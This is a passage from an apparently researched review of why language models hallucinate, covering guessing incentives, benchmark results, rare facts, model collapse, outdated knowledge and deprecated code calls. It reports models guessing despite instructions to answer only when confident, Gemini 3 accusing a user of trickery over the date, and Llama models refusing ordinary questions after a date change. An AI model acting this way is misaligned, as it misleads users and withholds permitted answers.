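points from answering, which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would on average lose a point by answering. They want such penalties in the main benchmarks, including those for programming, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence beside dozens of others that reward guessing. Web search does not remove the problem, since a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing.

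Kalai and colleagues argue that gaps in the corpus determine which questions a model cannot answer, and that grading influences whether it guesses at them. The arithmetic about guessing is beyond dispute, but it does not show how much benchmark scores influence the way developers train their models. Kalai and colleagues support that part of the argument mainly by showing how common this grading is.

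### Results from tests that penalise wrong answers

One test measures the two parts separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 expert-level questions on law, health, software and other fields to 36 models. The models could not search the web, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one costs a point, and the net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate in this test is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

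$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

In the first results, from November 2025, only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The two most accurate, Grok 4 and GPT-5, both answered 39 per cent correctly, but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 per cent. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, although its accuracy was only 36 per cent.

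The same pattern continued into 2026. In a later round of results from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but a lower net score than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports the hallucination rates of all three. After Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the top two net scores were 44 and 43. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

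| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 81% | ≈ −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | ≈ 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | ≈ 46% | 36% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | ≈ 55% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | ≈ 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | ≈ 57% | 67 |

The values marked ≈ are calculated from the other two in the row. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 per cent of the questions correctly, and gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all questions. It had smaller gaps in knowledge than Claude Opus 4.7 but guessed much more often, despite instructions not to.

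Most of the progress among the top models has come from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer to over half of the questions it does not get right, but there are far fewer of those questions. Google's latest models have improved by declining more of the questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon hallucination rates of only 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8 per cent, and its name indicates that it has just 1.7 billion parameters. A model evidently doesn't need to be large to decline questions it can't answer, as Kalai and colleagues had argued.

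These results fit the view that training can change how often a model guesses without changing its knowledge. They don't show that different grading caused the change, because developers don't say why their models decline to answer more often. The test also doesn't measure how often each fact occurs in the training text, so some wrong answers may be memorised errors rather than guesses about facts the model never saw.

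The better-known rankings have at least begun to include penalties. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis included this test in its revised set of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis also runs a separate test of legal work, in which a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement.

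The size of the penalty can decide which model scores highest. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. If each wrong answer lost it 9 points instead of 1, the same answers would score about −29, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher unless it had answered almost nothing correctly. A model might answer differently if it were told about the larger penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question.

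## Sparse data: counting how often a fact appears

The singleton bound concerns facts that are missing from a corpus. Many other facts, known as the "long tail", do appear, but each in only a few documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how well models learn these facts. They counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions and compared the counts with the models' accuracy.

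A search for exact words would miss most of the documents that state a fact, because writers phrase it in different ways. Kandpal and colleagues looked for pairs of names instead. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the method works as follows:

1. An entity linker, a program that matches words in a text to entries in a database, goes through the corpus and lists the people, places and things that each document mentions.
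2. The same program finds the names in the question and in its accepted answers. The most common one among the answers is Florence, and the name in the question that shares the most documents with it is Dante.
3. Every document that mentions both Dante and Florence counts as relevant.

Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving Dante's birthplace. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something useful. The counts are therefore about three times higher than the number of documents that contain the answer. Counting only documents with both names is still necessary, because among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of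 documents with only one of the names did not predict accuracy.

The largest model tested, an open model called BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about 10 relevant documents and over 55 per cent of those with about 10,000. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on average with each tenfold increase in relevant documents. Smaller models and a second set of questions showed the same pattern.

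People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so confusing wording probably doesn't explain why models do worse on questions about rare facts. The facts themselves may still be harder to learn.

### Removing the documents

Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether having more relevant documents causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions (about 30 per cent of the corpus), and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had had few, because the first model seldom answered them correctly anyway.

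The second model also had 30 per cent less training, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, so they could not subtract this decline. But a slight decline is unlikely to explain the large drops, so the experiment is still good evidence that the model learned the answers from those documents.

### Larger models, larger corpora and retrieval

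Accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of BLOOM's size. If the line continued, a model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match people, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. (Kandpal and colleagues put the figure at $10^{15}$ elsewhere in the same paper.) The extrapolation showed that size alone was a poor remedy, though it is too long to serve as a forecast. The researchers also doubted that collecting more text would help much. Five separately collected corpora ranked the questions by number of relevant documents in almost the same order, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, so the same facts tended to be rare in all of them.

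*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, which does not require access to the corpus. Its test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored about 15 per cent and GPT-3 only 19 per cent. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues took a more favourable view of model size, perhaps because page views measure interest in a subject, not how often the particular fact appears in writing.

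Retrieval helped much more. When Mallen and colleagues added one paragraph from Wikipedia to each prompt, a model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on questions about the least popular subjects than GPT-3 did without retrieval. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate, because the retrieved paragraph could be misleading. Retrieving only for less popular subjects raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

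Those scores are now out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79 per cent from memory on the Artificial Analysis test. A year earlier, the best models scored 39 per cent on an easier version. Memorised test questions do not seem to explain the scores, because Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between published and private questions across 86 models.

Part of the improvement probably comes from larger corpora, despite the doubts of Kandpal and colleagues. They described models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). Model size may matter too. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that more parameters and more pretraining could explain why Grok 4 was then the most accurate model.

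Retrieval still helps most where recall is weak. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 per cent on questions answered from memory and 73.2 per cent on tasks that allowed web search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 and 83.8 per cent. The two sets of tasks differed, so the gaps between scores are only a rough guide to the value of searching.

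### How many times a model must see a fact

In a real corpus, researchers cannot control how often a fact appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained models on invented biographies. Each one gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, all chosen at random, so a model can only memorise them. They measured this knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Leaving out the name, a biography contains

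$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The numbers in the brackets are the possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers.

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, in any wording. Models could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. A model with 100 million parameters could hold roughly 4.2 million biographies after 1,000 exposures and 2.1 million after 100. These limits held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters.

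At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than that. Lack of room is therefore unlikely to be the main reason large models miss rare facts. The model sees a rare fact only a few times and has to learn it alongside a great deal of other text.

To measure the effect of that other text, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training data with "junk" biographies of other people. The table shows how much the models could store about the people of interest, compared with the result for 100 exposures and no junk.

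| Exposures to each useful fact | Junk text | Marker on useful text | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million people | no | one twentieth |
| 300 | 100 million people | no | one third |
| 600 | 100 million people | no | two thirds |
| 1,000 | 100 million people | no | about three quarters |
| 100 | 1,000 people | no | unchanged |
| 100 | 100 million people | yes | half |
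| 300 | 100 million people | yes | unchanged |

The junk contained no false statements. Most of the 100 million people never appeared in training, so the model learned almost nothing about them as a group, yet the biographies it did see still interfered with the facts it could have learned. Junk about only 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the model soon learned it. Adding text full of details that appear only once can therefore make a model worse at moderately rare facts.

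The marker was a special token at the start of each useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. During training, the model learned to prioritize storing text with the marker, without any instruction about what the marker meant. This remedy is simple, but the experiment used small models and a much clearer division between useful text and junk than exists on the web.

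### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model can also store a repeated fact in its parameters without being able to use it to answer questions. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that when each biography always appeared in the same words, a model could complete the biography but could answer almost no questions about it. Varying the wording of each biography solved the problem.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in 13 large models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of them is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the club and two asked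 for the band. The models answered each question eight times, and the score for a question was

$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

where $c$ and $i$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A fact counted as stored if $g$ was above 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the article. It counted as known only if $g$ was above 0.5 on all four questions without it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. When they answered without first reasoning in writing, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with its results for the least viewed fifth.

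| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

For the least viewed pages, the model could give about 60 per cent of the facts without reasoning. It had stored about another 35 per cent but could not recall them, and it had not stored the remaining 5.5 per cent. Most of its errors on rare facts were therefore failures of recall.

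The smallest model in the test, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter version. As these models grew, a larger share of their remaining errors came from failing to recall facts they had stored.

Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but could not give immediately, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts it had not stored. Since none of the questions needed several steps, this suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has already learned. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the right answer could be identified perfectly from a model's internal state, but the model was unlikely to generate it even once in many attempts.

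The high storage figures do not apply to every rare fact. Even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page is more prominent than a birthday in a single obituary, and other websites often copy Wikipedia. The storage test also gave the model about 100 words of context, which might sometimes have helped it guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

### Missing fields and languages

Sparse data can affect a whole subject, because a fact can be well known within a field and still be rare in the corpus as a whole. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) reports a separate evaluation by the same researchers, in which five open-weight models answered 65.5 per cent of questions from niche fields wrongly, compared with 43.3 per cent of general questions. In an older test, *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered only 16 per cent of questions about the most popular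 academic subjects.

Less-used languages have a similar problem. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports higher hallucination rates in Danish and Icelandic than in English and German, with the highest rate in Icelandic. Missing knowledge may not explain all of the difference. The program that detected hallucinations was less reliable in languages with less training data, and may have flagged too many correct passages. Models also split unfamiliar words into more tokens, which gives the program more chances to flag something.

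Developers sometimes leave gaps in training data deliberately. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed medical text from pretraining data while trying to preserve related knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects that a developer might not want a model to learn. Their results suggest that a model can learn from short medical passages in documents about other subjects, so they filtered individual tokens, not just whole documents. A model with such a gap could still write fluent medical advice from the little it had learned, but its developer would know about the gap and could train the model to decline medical questions.

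### Text written by other models

A growing share of web text comes from language models, and training on it may make rare facts rarer. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model is trained on text generated by the previous one. In the decline they call model collapse, the models first lose rare content and later produce output that barely resembles the original text.

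Rare content goes first because of chance. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and a fact makes up a share $q$ of its statements. If the model writes $M$ statements for its successor, the probability that none of them contains the fact is

$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-qM}$$

With a million statements, a fact that makes up one in a million has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing. For a fact ten times as common, the chance is about 0.005 per cent. If the successor is trained only on this text, it cannot recover a fact that has disappeared. A fact that survives one round can still disappear in the next.

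To test the effect on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue every passage in the training set, trained a new model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Their performance on real text declined, though only slightly when each round kept a random 10 per cent of the original text. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text and did not test whether they could still recall rare facts.

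Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the wider alarm about model collapse. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers, and argue that the worst predictions assume developers throw away all their old data after each round. In practice, model-written text accumulates alongside human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) presents evidence that in that case performance gets somewhat worse, then levels off.

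*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this. Its mathematical result is that collapse persists in mixed data unless the share of model-written text shrinks towards zero. Much of the conflict comes from differing definitions of collapse, since performance can stop falling and still remain below what real data alone would give. The training method also matters. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which mixing real and synthetic data leaves an error that more data cannot remove, but training in two stages avoids it.

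*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports steady gains in mathematics from adding more model-written text. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a model can learn a method from many invented problems but can't learn a missing fact, such as someone's birthday, from invented text.

Even Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare content to disappear, though they say it is unclear how much or how fast. Keeping the original documents prevents a fact from vanishing, but new text can still make it harder to learn. Based on Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, model-written pages that repeat common facts should do little damage, but pages full of one-off invented details could do a lot. They saw a mild form of this damage when Llama 2 rewrote the biographies they used and added irrelevant details, which slightly reduced how much the larger models could store. Nobody seems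 to have measured the effect in a full-sized web corpus.

### Whether architecture matters more than data

Some researchers argue that hallucination comes mainly from the design of the models, and that poor data only makes it worse. They blame attention, the mechanism that lets most language models draw on any earlier token when predicting the next one. Attention retrieves whatever seems related without checking whether it is true. On this view, a rare fact makes hallucination worse by giving attention less information to retrieve.

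Sadi and colleagues tested part of this argument by comparing two families of base models trained on The Pile. Pythia uses attention, while Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text. Both families divide text into tokens in the same way. The largest model tested from each family, with 2.8 billion parameters, correctly answered only 3 of 200 difficult questions from SimpleQA. On 182 of the questions, both models gave wrong answers.

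The families differed when the prompt contained a falsehood. The researchers used 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and placed a false version of each among unrelated true statements. They varied the false statement's position and the length of the text, which gave 666 prompts per model.

| Pythia / Mamba parameters | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
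| 410 million / 370 million | 97% | 64% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 98% | 81% |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 97% | 28% |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 98% | 85% |

Greater knowledge does not explain Mamba's resistance, because the gap remained on facts that both models in a pair answered correctly without the text. An inability to read the planted line does not explain it either. When the text contained a true fact that the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model did not know, the model usually gave the right answer, although this check covered only eight facts.

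So architecture strongly affected whether a false statement in the prompt led to a false answer, which matters for systems that retrieve documents. The evidence on recall is much weaker. With 3 correct answers out of 200, either model's true accuracy on such questions could be from about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent, so one design could be several times better at recalling rare facts and this test might not detect it. The two families also differ in more than attention, and Mamba's resistance to false statements showed no clear trend with model size. All the models were small, and none had further training.

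Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that a model's architecture can affect how well it learns rare facts. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, every architecture they tried stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100, models built like Llama or Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than those built like GPT-2. That difference is small compared with the twentyfold loss from junk text.

Sadi and colleagues never varied the training data, so their experiment cannot show that data merely amplifies a fault in the model's design. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted training documents but kept the architecture the same, the model no longer gave the answers that those documents had supported.

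Sadi and colleagues' other experiment also points to gaps in knowledge. They collected 111 answers in which one of three fine-tuned models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much, so the improvement did not come from returning the models to a correct fact they had already stored. When asked the question again on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases. Sadi and colleagues attribute the original errors to missing knowledge, but asking again cannot distinguish a fact that a model never stored from one it stored and could not recall.

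## Outdated data: answers and code that used to be right

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*, ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. This answer would have been correct a day earlier. Perplexity, a search service that advertises "real-time answers", also disputed the capture, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

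A model can give an outdated answer for any of three reasons:

- The fact changed after training ended, so the corpus has only the old version. This is what happened with Maduro.
- The corpus has both versions, but more copies of the old one.
- The model misjudges today's date and treats an earlier year as the present.

ChatGPT could not have learned about a raid that happened after it was trained, whatever training data its developers chose. But developers can correct a surplus of old copies before training starts.

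### Whether an outdated answer is a hallucination

Cossio counts outdated facts as hallucinations, in a category called "temporal disorientation" that makes up 12 per cent of identified cases. The category also includes claims that were never true, such as Cossio's example of model output naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature.

An outdated answer is a factuality error if it is presented as current. Someone who asks who the mayor is wants to know who the mayor is now, so "Ortega is the mayor" is an error if Ortega has left office, while "Ortega was mayor at the end of 2024" is not. One can argue that the model has invented nothing, because it has accurately reproduced text that was once correct. Nobody would call the Soviet Union in a 1985 atlas a hallucination, but an atlas has a date on its cover and a chatbot's answer usually doesn't. Liu, Gangal and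 colleagues require testers to state which world they compare an output with, and for changing facts that world needs a date. The error is less disputable when the prompt itself contains the new fact and the model still gives the old one, because that is also a faithfulness error.

### When old copies outnumber new ones

Suppose 900 documents in a corpus name Ortega as mayor and 100 name Haddad, who has since replaced Ortega, with nothing in the surrounding text to show which is current. The training loss is lowest when the model gives Ortega a probability of 90 per cent and Haddad 10 per cent. A chatbot that always picks the most probable name will answer Ortega, even though the right answer appeared a hundred times in training.

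This imbalance shrinks slowly. If writers add 100 pages about Haddad every year and nobody deletes the old ones, the two names will have equal numbers of pages after eight more years, by which time Haddad may have left office too. Combining several copies of the web can make the imbalance worse. If a developer uses five web crawls that each contain the 900 old pages, and only the latest contains the 100 new ones, the corpus has 4,500 old documents and Haddad's share falls to 2.2 per cent.

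A developer can push the other way by including each new document several times. With $o$ old documents, $n$ new ones and $k$ copies of each new one, the new answer's share is

$$\frac{kn}{o + kn}$$

With 900 old documents and 100 new ones, including each new document three times raises Haddad's share to 25 per cent, and including each ten times raises it to 53 per cent.

These figures apply only to questions that don't indicate the date. If the newer pages often mention 2026, a model can learn to connect that year with Haddad, so a question that includes the year may get the right answer.

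### Measuring the effective cutoff

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' knowledge is current up to that date. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version of that source the model fits best. This date can differ between sources, so a model might have recent news but an old tax code.

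They measured it for Wikipedia in four steps:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They calculated the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They rescaled the monthly averages so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The month with the 0 is the effective cutoff.

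Perplexity is the loss per token, converted into a number of choices:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. If an article names a new president from May 2021 onwards and the model predicts the old name, the later versions will have higher perplexity. The method needs no access to the training data, and it gave consistent results with as few as 100 articles.

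As a check, Cheng and colleagues applied their method to New York Times articles, which don't have competing versions. For models whose last web crawl dates from 2020, perplexity rose on articles from early 2020, as expected.

The Wikipedia results were less reassuring. The table includes two newer models that van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested with the same method in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

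| Model | Newest training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | March 2020 (Wikipedia copy) | March 2020 | none |
| FalconRW | February 2023 (web crawl) | January 2020 | 3 years |
| OLMo | early 2023 (Wikipedia copy) | February or March 2020 | 3 years |
| RedPajama | March 2023 (Wikipedia copy) | June 2019 | almost 4 years |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 (stated cutoff) | May 2019 | 4½ years |
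| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 (stated cutoff) | September 2018 | 5 years |

The collected articles stop in April 2023, so the method could not have returned a later date for the last two models. This limit explains only eight months of their gaps.

RedPajama's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model still fitted the mid-2019 versions of the articles best. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of open training data for text resembling the articles, and matched each result to the monthly version it was closest to. In RedPajama's data, more than 80 per cent of the results matched versions from before 2023.

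One cause is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and leave them unchanged for years, so a Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 includes versions dating back to 2016. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but the copies on other sites still gave the model an effective cutoff of January 2020.

The other cause is that near-copies survive deduplication, the removal of repeated text. The developers of C4, a widely used web corpus, deleted repeated three-sentence passages, yet Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that differed only in spacing. Elsewhere, copies differed only in citation numbers. The direct copy of Wikipedia typically contains each article once, so the older versions of an article outnumber the one in that copy.

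The Pile shows the opposite effect. Its creators deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the models trained on it have a sharp minimum at that date. Cheng and colleagues also tested versions of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, which had no sharp minimum and an earlier effective cutoff. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that the number of copies sets the effective cutoff, because the main difference between the models is whether their training data was deduplicated.

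Perplexity only measures how well a model predicts an article's wording, and Cheng and colleagues did not ask the models any questions. Rescaling also hides how deep the minimum is. A model scores 0 for 2019 whether it fits that year's articles slightly better or much better than those of 2023, and a model with only a slight difference might still give many of the newer facts.

### How developers state cutoffs

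Developers now give more precise cutoff dates for their models. *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, compares these dates with measured cutoffs. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge up to February 2025 and training data up to July 2025. The measured cutoff was February. Google's stated date for Gemini matched the measured one, March 2026. OpenAI's dates for its Sol and Astra models, 16 February and 30 April 2026, were somewhat earlier than the measurements suggested. *FinCutBench* found no stated cutoff for the four Qwen models it covered.

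These gaps are much smaller than those Cheng and colleagues found, but the two tests measure different things. A model can contain information about the financial events of early 2026 and still fit an old version of an encyclopaedia article.

A model's own statement of its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B ends in September 2023, whereas OpenAI gives a cutoff of July 2024 and the model itself gives September 2021. The model refused only 32 per cent of questions about events after the measured cutoff, so it attempted most of the questions it was least able to answer. A developer's stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and describes a version of GPT-4o that denies knowing about anything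 after October 2023, its stated cutoff.

### Misjudging today's date

The day before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, whose pretraining data ended in 2024, accused him of trickery but accepted the date once it could search the web. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when a writer asked the model to edit a newsletter about recent events, its reasoning treated the text as fiction because it was set in 2025.

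A model that places itself in the wrong year can therefore reject a correct source for being recent. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two tests to study where a model's sense of the year comes from. One relies on verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after a future year it should predict "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones. In 13 base models, this was within 10 months of the end of the training data on average.

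The other test is to ask the model what year it is. Base versions of OLMo 2, whose data ended in 2023, gave different years for different wordings, averaging between 2011 and 2016. Their typical confidence was about 5 per cent. The most frequent years in their pretraining data were 2008 and 2010. After fine-tuning, all ten wordings produced 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples. A model's answer to "What year is it?" thus comes mostly from a small set of examples written shortly before its release, and will be wrong for most of the time people use the model.

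Developers usually deal with this by putting the date in the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 target years. When asked the year, the models gave the target year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it in only 1.7 per cent. A model can therefore repeat the right date without adjusting its verb tenses to match. Neither test measured whether the models also kept using outdated facts.

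The date in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines chat templates, the fixed text that software adds around a user's message. Llama's template has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above today's date. Changing the date significantly lowered the accuracy of some Llama models on ordinary test questions, largely because they refused to answer. Four other developers' templates also include both a cutoff and the date, but their models showed no significant loss of accuracy.

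### Code that calls old functions

Software libraries are collections of ready-made functions that other programs can call. When developers retire a function, they first deprecate it, warning programmers to stop using it and usually naming a replacement. Later they remove it, and code that still calls it fails. For example, `numpy.histogram` replaced `scipy.histogram`, a function in the numerical library SciPy.

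Outdated knowledge is much easier to check for software libraries than for most subjects, because release notes list which version changed which function, and a tester can install that version and run the code. Checking whether a mayor has changed, by contrast, requires finding a reliable source and a date. Running the code can miss deprecated functions, which normally keep working until they are removed, so a tester also has to search the code for their names. It can also miss a function that has kept its name but changed its behaviour, because the code may return a different result without any error.

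*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025) was the first study to measure how often models complete code with deprecated functions. The researchers collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight popular Python libraries, then gave seven models 28,125 pieces of unfinished code to complete. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a deprecated usage rate of 25 to 38 per cent.

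Old code is common in training data because programmers rarely update it. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22 per cent of deprecated calls. A corpus can therefore contain far more examples of the old call than of the new one, even when it includes the new function, its documentation and the deprecation notice.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) separates the effect of outdated knowledge from general difficulty by comparing functions that changed between library versions with functions that stayed the same. For most models, accuracy on the changing functions fell as the library version became newer, while accuracy on the stable ones hardly changed, so newer versions are not simply harder to write code for. Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference for any model family, which suggests that the models had not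 learned which call belongs to which version.

Ashik and colleagues tested whether models use a new function when the prompt describes it. They collected 270 changes (45 deprecations, 128 modifications and 97 additions) from library versions released after December 2023. They asked eleven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, to write a short example for each change.

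| Result | Short description of the change only | Description and full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that used the new function at all | 74.6% | higher |
| Of those, examples that ran | 42.6% | 66.4% |

With only the short description, about a quarter of the examples did not reflect the change. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only about 32 per cent of all examples both used the new function and ran. Having models reason first and instructing them to check the finished code for old functions and invented arguments raised the share that ran by 11 percentage points.

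Outdated training data explains only part of this. Among the examples that did not use the new function, 16.4 per cent called the old version, while 42.1 per cent left the function out. Many of the examples that failed to run had wrong or invented arguments, as one would expect with any unfamiliar function. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards, but a coding assistant with web access can fail on the same kind of problem. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes one that could look up the right call for a mathematical function in a specified library version but still did not solve the task.

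*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* proposes two simple repairs that leave the model unchanged. One is a program that replaces known deprecated calls after the model has written them, and the other is an instruction in the prompt to avoid them. *GitChameleon 2.0* notes that direct replacement has achieved high repair rates. But direct replacement works only for functions on a list, and changing the name isn't enough if the new function takes different arguments.

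### Questions about recent events, with and without search

Web search is the most common remedy for outdated knowledge. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) measured its effect with 200 questions about news from November and December 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models could run up to five searches and open up to five pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested search-augmented models on 144 questions whose answers often change.

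| Test | Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveNewsBench* | GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| *LiveNewsBench* | Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| *LiveNewsBench* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
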